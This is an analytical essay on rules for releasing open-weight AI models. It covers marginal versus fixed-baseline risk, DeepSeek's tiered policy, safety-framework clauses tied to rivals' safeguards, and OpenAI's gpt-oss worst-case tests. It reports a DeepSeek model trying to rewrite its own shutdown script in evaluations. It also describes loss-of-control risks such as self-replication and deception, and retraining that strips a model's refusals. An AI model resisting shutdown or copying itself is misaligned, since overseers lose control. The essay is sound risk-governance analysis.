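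But railways differ from open-weight models in two ways. The French guide leaves out suspicious packages and vandalism, so it offers little guidance on people who intend harm. And when inspectors reject a dangerous tram, nobody rides on it, whereas if a government blocks a model equivalent to one already public, attackers can still download the public one. The rail rules show how to choose a respectable baseline, but not that blocking a model does any good when an equivalent is already available.

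### The five asbestos mines

GovAI's hypothetical legal case comes closer to the real problem. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference, so its marginal contribution is zero, even though the companies together caused all the harm. Preventing the disease would have required four of the five to protect the worker.

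GovAI says courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable anyway. They would set aside the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. GovAI also thinks a company could be in a weaker legal position if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then relaxed them because a rival had none. It could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. GovAI does not offer this as a full legal analysis.

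The analogy shows that "it would have happened anyway" need not excuse anyone, and here the marginal risk calculation does give the answer that the critics reject. The analogy fits best when an attacker combines several models with different strengths, since each then contributes to the harm. It fits less well when the attacker uses only one, because all five mines exposed the worker to dust, while a model the attacker never downloaded contributed nothing to the attack.

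Courts also decide who should pay after an injury. The prospect of paying might make all five companies more careful, which is a good reason for the rule, but it affects only companies within the courts' jurisdiction. A developer whose foreign rivals have already published their models cannot assume that its own restraint will lead them to hold back.

GovAI still calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general. It objects to comparisons with competitors' models, and it asks for more analysis and public discussion before anyone treats them as best practice.

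### Who chooses the comparison

Petropoulos and colleagues complain that the decision to release an open-weight model "rests solely on the judgment of their developers". In their example, OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss after retraining a copy for malicious tasks and judging that copy not substantially more dangerous than other available models. They grant that this approach may seem sensible, but point out that OpenAI followed its own internal framework without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Petropoulos and colleagues want shared standards with stricter conditions for more advanced models.

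Developers choose the baseline, the tests, the comparison models and the increase that counts as significant, and they gain commercially from a favourable result. GovAI adds that a company may know little about a rival's safeguards and may be inclined to overrate its own. In rail, by contrast, state inspectors or independent assessors examine such choices, although British companies may pick their assessor, subject to restrictions.

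This complaint is more about oversight than baselines. A developer that sets its own risk limit and decides whether its model exceeds that limit has just as much freedom. Outside review would improve either method.

### Objections to a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline can forbid a release that would not change the total risk. With a cap of 50 successes in the invented example, a developer could not publish a model that matches today's strongest ones, even if it were much better at Swahili. The total would stay at 100, and Swahili speakers would lose a useful tool. This objection is strong for a single developer arriving late, and two replies only limit how widely it applies. First, few releases leave the risk exactly unchanged, since a new model may be cheaper, easier to run or better known. Second, if most developers expect to face a cap, fewer will publish the model that first breaks it.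 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points to a danger in the opposite approach. If companies take account of the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Critics can also argue that when total risk exceeds a limit, something has to change, but not necessarily the next model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer of GLM-5.2, makes the threshold depend partly on society's ability to withstand harm. A model that is above the threshold one year can be below it in a later year if hospitals have fixed their software or DNA suppliers have begun to check their orders. Defenders can therefore reduce total risk even though nobody can recall the weights.

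The second difficulty is that absolute risk is hard to measure. GovAI notes that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and that there is little evidence for estimating absolute risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparisons for a similar reason. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often cannot measure how accurate either one is, but it can still examine how the two differ.

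This is a serious problem for a risk limit and a smaller one for a fixed baseline, which also requires measuring only a difference. Meta measured such a difference by giving some teams Llama 3 and the others only the internet. But the experiment gets harder to repeat over time, because search engines now show AI-written answers and most volunteers will have learned some of what they know from a chatbot.

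Researchers are also trying to estimate absolute risk directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps and applies them to AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, estimate the numbers without AI, and then use test results to judge how AI changes them. A toy version looks like this:

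| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100 million |
| With AI | 2,000 | 5% | $5 million | $500 million |

The same table gives the total, $500 million, and the increase over a fixed baseline, $400 million. It also gives a prediction that analysts can compare with yearly estimates of real harm. If a risk model forecasts ten times the damage and those estimates show no change, analysts know that they should review the model. They can do this for common crimes such as ransomware, but the check is of little use for an engineered pandemic, where a good estimate matters most and there are hardly any past cases to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

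Regulators can set limits without having a reliable figure for everything. STRMTG considers a purely quantitative safety case unsuitable for a whole transport system, because too many factors are involved. ORR's numerical targets apply to the failure of certain electronic functions, not to the entire railway. AI developers do something comparable when they set limits on dangerous capabilities, which they can test, instead of on expected deaths. However, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability test leaves out other things that affect the risk, such as how many people are trying to attack.

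Finally, someone has to choose the limit, and no calculation can show that a cap should be 50 successes rather than 40. van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, found the same weakness in the coloured charts that railway engineers use to sort risks by probability and severity, where the people using the chart decide for themselves what the categories mean. A comparison with existing models has the same problem, because someone must choose its tolerance, even if it is zero. Aviation and nuclear regulators at least publish their numbers, so others can dispute them. For AI, it is harder to decide whose limit would count, since a cap set by one government does not stop a company in another country from publishing a model that people everywhere can download.

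## Rules that combine a comparison with a limit

A developer can compare a new model with existing ones and also set a limit. The outcome depends on whether a model has to pass both tests or only one. In the invented example, suppose the developer sets a limit of 50, so a model fails this test if more than 50 people in 1,000 would succeed with it. It fails the comparison if more people would succeed with it than with the strongest model already available.

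| Successes with the new model | Successes with the strongest existing model | If it must pass both tests | If it must pass only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | Refuse | Publish |
| 40 | 100 | Publish | Publish |
| 100 | 100 | Refuse | Publish |
| 110 | 100 | Refuse | Refuse |

If a model had to pass both tests, the rule would block any model that gives attackers even slightly more help than the last one. If it had to pass only one, the limit would stop applying as soon as any developer had exceeded it.

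The limit in this table applies to what people can do with the new model, not to total risk, so it would not block a harmless model just because existing models had already exceeded the limit.

Companies' policies don't fit either rule neatly. DeepSeek uses the comparison to decide how closely to examine a model before publishing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have adopted clauses that allow them to weaken their own safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

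### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. The document was gone from the company's website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 观察者网 based on a copy that users had saved. The text may therefore not be final.

The policy covers four domains:

- Cyberattacks, mainly large-scale ones.
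- Chemical and biological risks, meaning help with any stage of making or using a weapon, from design to release.
- Harmful manipulation, through persuasion or deception, of large populations or of people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The reporter 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the behaviours this covers.

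In each domain, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek asks these questions separately for published weights and for its hosted service, so a model that passes for the hosted service may fail for open release.

DeepSeek also has to test every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% without them. Testing without the filters is still less demanding than a worst-case test, because it leaves the model's refusals in place.

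DeepSeek then assigns the model to a tier in each domain by comparing it with two groups of models. One consists of open-weight models that anyone can download. The other, the frontier reference set, consists of leading closed models. The reporter 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the conditions for each tier:

| Tier | Level in the domain | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
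|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference set | Carry out a red-line analysis; apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; test without filters and consider a staged release; obtain the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | Carry out a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; obtain the ethics committee's approval |

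A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable regardless of what other companies have released, so it works as a risk limit. The company bases its red lines on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They take account of where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. The safety margin is the distance between the remaining risk and the red line.

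The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the people who test a model to be independent of those who manage its release, which should help keep commercial pressure from influencing the results. People inside the company still make the final decision, and some of them work on its products.

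Each risk estimate must record how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, the model's marginal contribution (what one release adds), and its cumulative contribution (what a series of releases adds up to). But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews notes, so no particular cumulative total automatically blocks a release.

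### One model in four domains

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model, M, and scores it from 0 to 100 in each domain. The numbers here are invented.

| Domain | Strongest open-weight model | M | Closed frontier | M's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 58 | 70 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 64 | 64 | 72 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 47 | 45 | L3 |

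M scores 56 on average, compared with 53.5 for the open-weight models and 65.5 for the closed ones. An overall ranking would put M well within L2 and hide its result on loss of control. The policy avoids this by assigning a separate tier in each domain.

M needs only the ordinary assessment for cyberattacks, but it needs the full L2 treatment for manipulation, even though it only matches a model that anyone can already download. This is stricter than what the counterfactual argument or Meta's former "uniquely enable" test would require. M would have passed Meta's test for manipulation.

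In the chemical and biological domain, DeepSeek has to analyse M against the red line and prefer safeguards that survive release. Filtering the training data is the most durable of these, but M is already trained, so DeepSeek would have to retrain it from scratch or use a method that attackers can undo more easily. A developer who expects a model to reach L2 therefore has good reason to filter the data before training.

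Loss of control is the hardest case. Suppose the red line is a model that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there without human help. Testers divide the task into ten steps, and M never gets past the third. The committee must decide without a formula whether this margin is sufficient. It might reasonably worry that M would get further with better software tools, which other people could build after the release.

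DeepSeek cannot release M's weights for three domains and withhold them for the fourth, so the weights stay private unless the committee is satisfied about loss of control. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could still offer M as a hosted service if M passed the separate assessment for that channel. 观察者网 reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, plan to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks because of the risks of open release.

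### Which parts move with the market

Now suppose DeepSeek withholds M while other companies keep releasing open and closed models. Six months later, the best open-weight scores in the four domains are 68, 61, 70 and 50, and the closed frontier for loss of control has risen from 45 to 55. M has not changed, but it is now in L1 in all four domains. Under the tiers, it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

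Better closed models alone can lower M's tier. If the closed frontier for loss of control rose to 55 and no new open-weight model came out, M would still drop from L3 to L2 in that domain. DeepSeek could therefore reach a lower tier by waiting. The wait might be short, because open-weight models now follow closed ones closely in cyber capability.

The red lines, such as the one against models that copy themselves, do not change when other companies publish models. However, the tiers do not require DeepSeek to check an L1 model against the red lines, so a model that crosses one would still count as L1 if a competitor had already published a slightly stronger model that also crosses it.

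DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, so the ordinary assessment could still stop a dangerous L1 model. But the evaluators would have to notice the danger without the red-line analysis, which is designed to find it. Requiring that analysis for every model above a fixed level of capability, whatever its tier, would solve this problem and add little work, because most models would never reach that level.

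The tiers have two other weaknesses. First, they depend on test scores, which do not measure how much a model costs to run. A model that scored slightly below the strongest open-weight model would be in L1 even if attackers preferred it because it cost a fiftieth as much to run. Second, the definitions conflict if an open-weight model overtakes the closed ones in some domain. A new model that scored between them would be in L1 because it was below the strongest open-weight model, and in L3 because it was above the closed frontier. The sensible reading is that the stricter tier applies.

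### Lowering safeguards because a rival's are weaker

DeepSeek's comparison can add requirements to a release, whereas several American companies have written comparisons that can remove them. According to GovAI, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. Most of these clauses concern safeguards in general rather than the publication of weights, but they rest on the same counterfactual argument.

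OpenAI's version has the most conditions. It appeared in April 2025, in the second edition of the company's Preparedness Framework, and applies when another developer's model has a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it does four things:

1. It establishes that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
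2. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It shares information that supports its claim about the safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI's normal rules call for safeguards that stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 30. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to stop only 31 and still be more protective. If the rival has published its weights and users can remove all refusals, almost any safeguard would satisfy the second condition. Protection has to come from the first condition, which depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase in risk.

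The second condition prevents one kind of race. If two companies followed it, neither could use the other as a reason to lower its protections, since each would have to remain the more protective of the two. Protections could decline only if a third company had no such rule.

The condition is harder to meet with OpenAI's own open-weight models. Better refusals would do little to meet it, so OpenAI would need a safeguard that lasts, such as filtered training data.

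Anthropic made its clause much broader in October 2024. The original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Under the new provision, which Anthropic kept in May 2025, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

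In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government for regulation that would reduce the total to an acceptable level. This gives more weight to the total than OpenAI's clause does, because it recognizes that the total can be unacceptable even when the marginal risk is small. But the promise does not tie Anthropic's safeguards to the result, so they could stay at the lower level if the government did nothing.

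The other companies' provisions are shorter:

- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted this in September but kept a narrower provision on security, meaning the protection of weights against theft. It may lower the level of security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
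- Microsoft measures how much a model adds to existing tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models".
- Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond existing tools and public research. That could include other companies' models, although the framework is not explicit about it.

In their revisions, OpenAI and Anthropic gave themselves more room to consider rivals, while Google DeepMind gave itself less. Meta moved away from its "uniquely enable" test in April 2026. A company can rewrite such a clause at any time, so a promise of restraint is less reliable there than in a law or contract.

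GovAI breaks a company's decision to lower its safeguards into three judgements. The company has to determine that a rival's model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The first can be difficult even when the model is the company's own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

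The first two judgements are easier when the rival model is open-weight, because a company can download it, test it and see how quickly its refusals can be removed. The third is still difficult because, as GovAI points out, people could combine two models with slightly different strengths and do more harm than they could with either alone. A company would have to test such combinations as well as individual models before it could be confident that weaker safeguards made no difference.

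### Comparison in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these obligations, although following it does not conclusively prove that a company has met them. It treats comparison differently for security and for safety.

The Code's security provisions call for companies to protect their weights from theft, but exempt any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. Like DeepSeek's L1, the exemption requires the model to be below the public one, not just equal to it. But it removes only the duty to guard the weights and does not establish that publishing them would be safe.

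On safety, the Code lets a company do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company need not have independent evaluators test it. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable.
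- The company knows enough about it, including its abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A newer model therefore cannot serve as a reference just because it is public. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, would first need an assessment that found its risks acceptable. The British railway rule similarly requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe. The weak point is that models from before July 2025 can qualify without anyone having found their risks acceptable, as long as there is no good reason to think the risks are unacceptable.

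The new model also must not outperform the reference model on tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk. A company therefore cannot justify a much more dangerous model by pointing to a safe predecessor.

GovAI considers it unclear whether the Code lets a company cite competitors' models when deciding how much safety risk to accept, as opposed to how much testing to do. The Code's conditions for a reference model suggest that a reckless competitor's model should not qualify, but those conditions apply to a shortcut in the assessment and do not expressly forbid such comparisons elsewhere.

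### Tiered release proposals

Tse and colleagues also combine a comparison with a limit, but they separate the two more clearly than DeepSeek does. In their framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, the comparison determines how thoroughly to examine a model. A model that exceeds the closed frontier gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches the frontier gets standard evaluations, and one well below it needs only a simplified evaluation.

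The decision itself depends on the risk that remains after safeguards:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the refusals or retrain the model for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional safeguards | Release in stages or restrict access |
| Red | Crosses a red line | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

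Under this scheme, a model that crosses a red line stays in the red zone whatever other companies release. But once closed models were far ahead of M, it would get only a simplified evaluation, which might miss that it had crossed a red line. DeepSeek's tiers have a similar weakness, since both systems reduce scrutiny as other models improve.

The two systems also cover different risks. M's most serious result was on loss of control, which Tse and colleagues leave out of their analysis of open release because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk more than offering the same model through a hosted service. DeepSeek does assess loss of control, which is the more cautious choice when there is so little evidence either way.

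Tse and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because publication makes a model available to everyone at once, including professional teams that can strip out the safeguards and share the result with ordinary users. For example, a company that accepts up to 50 successes for a hosted model might accept only 30 for a model it plans to publish.

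For models in the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues suggest options between a hosted service and unrestricted publication. Their example is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, in which selected security partners tested the model first, more people then got access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to fix software before attackers can use the model, and gives the developer a chance to cancel publication. Once the weights are public, attackers have the same model they would have had without the stages, so the delay helps only if people use the time well.

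Under the framework, developers should also review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases has changed the appropriate threshold. They could lower the threshold because the total risk has risen, or raise it on the argument that attackers already have the capability. Raising it for that reason would turn the fixed limit back into a comparison with models already on the market.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on developers. It proposes that they open models only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. Being weaker than an existing model would not be enough, so M would not qualify merely by falling into L1. Some harmless models would stay closed because their developers could not afford to produce the evidence. Tiers that require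 little evidence for weak models and much more for strong ones would reduce this problem.

Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced models at the time in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not require it to publish one. DeepSeek has gone somewhat further by promising that each model's documentation will confirm that the company carried out the assessment, name the risks covered, summarise the results and explain why it decided to publish the model. Outsiders could then check whether the conclusions follow from the published results, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models.

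## How the difference has been measured for gpt-oss and Inkling

Any rule that compares a new model with existing ones requires someone to measure the difference. OpenAI published a detailed attempt when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The American company Thinking Machines Lab published a much shorter account for its model Inkling in July 2026. Both companies concluded that releasing their model's weights would add little or no risk beyond that already posed by existing models.

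### OpenAI's two questions

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and ran its risk tests on the larger, which has 117 billion parameters. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company set itself two questions:

- Could attackers retrain the model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks? High is a level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.
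- Would the release significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open-weight models?

The High level is a limit on risk, whereas judging whether a model advances open-weight models means comparing it with existing ones. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it.

To answer both questions, the company ran the worst-case tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can collect specialist data and retrain gpt-oss, but cannot build a similar model from scratch. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, notes that these assumptions leave out attackers who build on other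 people's retraining. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own work and publish the result, which an attacker could then use without the money and skill that OpenAI assumed retraining would take.

OpenAI made three versions of gpt-oss: one with its refusals removed, one with further training in biology and web browsing, and one with further training on hacking exercises. The first had a refusal rate close to zero and was no less capable than the original. OpenAI did not make a version for AI self-improvement, the remaining danger that its framework tracks, because it considered gpt-oss far from the framework's High level in that area and doubted that retraining would change this.

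For comparison, OpenAI used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and its own closed model, o3. In biology, it tested a non-public version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI used this version to estimate the most an attacker could get out of o3 by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous request into parts that look harmless.

### The biology results

OpenAI ran four biology tests itself. The table shows how the version of gpt-oss trained for biology compared with the open-weight models, and how well human experts did.

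| Test | gpt-oss after worst-case training | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | Within noise of all three open-weight models | About 20% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | About level with Kimi K2 | 80% (the experts' most common answers) |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 | 54% (80th percentile) |
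| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in procedures that are not online | Ahead of all three by a statistically significant margin | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

The retrained gpt-oss scored higher than the experts on the long-answer test. The version OpenAI released scored zero there because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would not have shown what an attacker could get from the model. Every model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the tests closest to practical laboratory problems.

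The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on everything else. In the model card, o3 comes first on the multiple-choice questions too. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the final one, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the reversal suggests that a one-point lead means little.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, covering work with pathogens, molecular biology, virology and advanced biology. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI says the browsing software used for R1 made its results somewhat uncertain. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are missing from these tests because they came out after SecureBio had finished.

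OpenAI had mainly been comparing gpt-oss with R1, and it added the two newer models partway through its assessment. It then cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had completed the assessment before they came out, the same version of gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance.

OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not significantly advance it. This finding contributed to its decision to publish.

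### The cyber results

For cyberattacks, OpenAI used five simulated networks and a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches, which a little more hacking practice would not fix.

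An attacker can also try repeatedly. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI compared these results only with o3 and not with any open-weight model, so it did not measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking abilities that people could already download. It argued instead that gpt-oss was below the High limit for cyberattacks, because OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High and gpt-oss was weaker than o3. That argument is reasonable and does not need a comparison with rival models. But it depended on open-weight models being poor at long attacks, and GLM-5.2's results in UK AISI's tests show that this is no longer true.

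### What unequal testing does to the result

OpenAI gave gpt-oss worst-case training but tested the open-weight rivals as their developers had released them, using trick prompts to get past refusals. The effect is easy to write down:

measured lead = score of the new model after extra training − score of the rival without it

true lead = measured lead − what the rival would gain from the same training

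Suppose a new model scores 57 after worst-case training and its rival scores 52 without that training. The measured lead is 5 points. If the same training would raise the rival's score by 4 points, the true lead is 1 point. If it would raise the rival's score by 7, the new model is 2 points behind.

The omission therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated the rivals and says it lacked the capacity to retrain every one. Overstating the relative danger of gpt-oss is safer than understating it. On the long answers, a rival that was not retrained still matched the retrained gpt-oss, so the evidence against added risk is stronger than it looks. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss led by 3 to 5 points, but nobody can tell how much of that lead would remain if the rivals had been retrained too.

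Extra training does not explain the lead on TroubleshootingBench, because gpt-oss was significantly ahead even before OpenAI retrained it. Web browsing may explain part of it, since OpenAI allowed gpt-oss to browse in some tests where the open-weight rivals could not. But experts based the questions on procedures that nobody can look up, which limits how much browsing could help. The lead is the best evidence in the study that gpt-oss brought something new, although the model still fell short of a good human expert.

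OpenAI also made one fairer comparison, testing the released gpt-oss and its rivals without browsing. On most tests, at least one rival scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. This comparison treats the models equally, but it doesn't show which would be the most dangerous after retraining, because models with similar scores beforehand may not improve equally.

Other errors make the added risk look smaller than it is. OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and it did not try to put back the dangerous material it had filtered out of the original training data. A more thorough attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Comparing gpt-oss with an unrestricted o3 also understates the added risk if o3 serves as a baseline, because real users of o3 faced refusals and could lose their accounts. If 90 people could succeed with an unrestricted o3, 60 with the o3 that OpenAI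 offers, and 85 with an open-weight model, the open-weight model is weaker than the unrestricted o3 but still adds 25 successes.

These errors do not cancel exactly, and nobody has measured their size. The results still suggest that a large jump in biological capability is unlikely, because rival models with no extra training scored only slightly lower on most tests. They are less useful for distinguishing a small increase from none, which matters if no increase is acceptable.

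### What "within noise" and "marginally above" allow

OpenAI described the retrained gpt-oss's biology results as "within noise or marginally above" those of the best open-weight models. "Within noise" means that chance could explain the difference between two scores. The models may still differ in capability, because a short or erratic test can miss a real difference.

Suppose two equally capable models each score about 50% on separate sets of 100 questions. Their scores will often differ by several points by chance, and only a difference of more than about 14 points is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 1,000 questions each, the threshold is about 4 points. A true lead of 8 points would therefore usually be undetectable on the short test but detectable on the long one. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. If a developer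 counts any difference "within noise" as a pass, a less precise test makes a pass more likely.

A better rule sets a tolerance and asks whether the plausible range for the lead stays below it. With an invented tolerance of 6 points, the two approaches can give opposite answers:

| Measured lead | 95% range for the true lead | If "within noise" counts as a pass | If the whole range must be below 6 |
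|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −8 to 12 | Pass | Not shown to be safe; test further |
| 4 points | 3 to 5 | Fail | Pass |
| 9 points | 7 to 11 | Fail | Fail |

In the top row, the test is too imprecise to rule out a 12-point lead. In the middle row, the new model is certainly better, but by less than the developer has decided to tolerate.

"Marginally above" is harder to apply because OpenAI did not publish a threshold for what counts as more than marginal, so it is unclear whether 3 to 5 points over R1 would exceed it. If every developer is allowed a marginal increase, the increases can add up over many releases.

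A small lead on a test can also mean a large increase in risk. If a task has ten steps that must each succeed at the first attempt, someone with an 80% chance of success at each step completes it 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 84% raises the completion rate to 17%, an increase of more than half. But the same improvement makes no difference if the person cannot obtain a necessary ingredient. OpenAI recognises that most of its tests are harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack. It also says that it treated test scores as the only thing affecting marginal risk, leaving out how easy a model is to run or retrain and how often it makes things up.

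### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. Six of these were highly urgent, and METR counts five of the six as implemented and one as partly addressed. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert scores. An error in that test could therefore have changed the verdict. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it, retested all the models and trained gpt-oss further in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

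The reviewers' advice also led OpenAI to add a test, apparently TroubleshootingBench, on laboratory procedures that are not online. So the clearest sign that gpt-oss was ahead of other open-weight models may have come from a test that OpenAI would not have run without that advice.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to state clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat scenarios and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Setting thresholds beforehand should stop a company from moving them after it sees the results, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the thresholds.

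OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR concentrated on whether an attacker could push gpt-oss to High, so its review provides little support for the comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement giving OpenAI the right to approve its published account. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

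### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as describing Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but a good base for people who want to customize a model.

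Since neither model was at the frontier, Thinking Machines Lab mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient". The company says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its adaptability or its accessibility would make a dangerous ability easier to use. OpenAI left out these factors, among others, when it reduced marginal risk to test scores.

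The assessment had three parts.

- Internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and its practical use in weapons and cyberattacks, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages through text, images and audio. Thinking Machines reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models.
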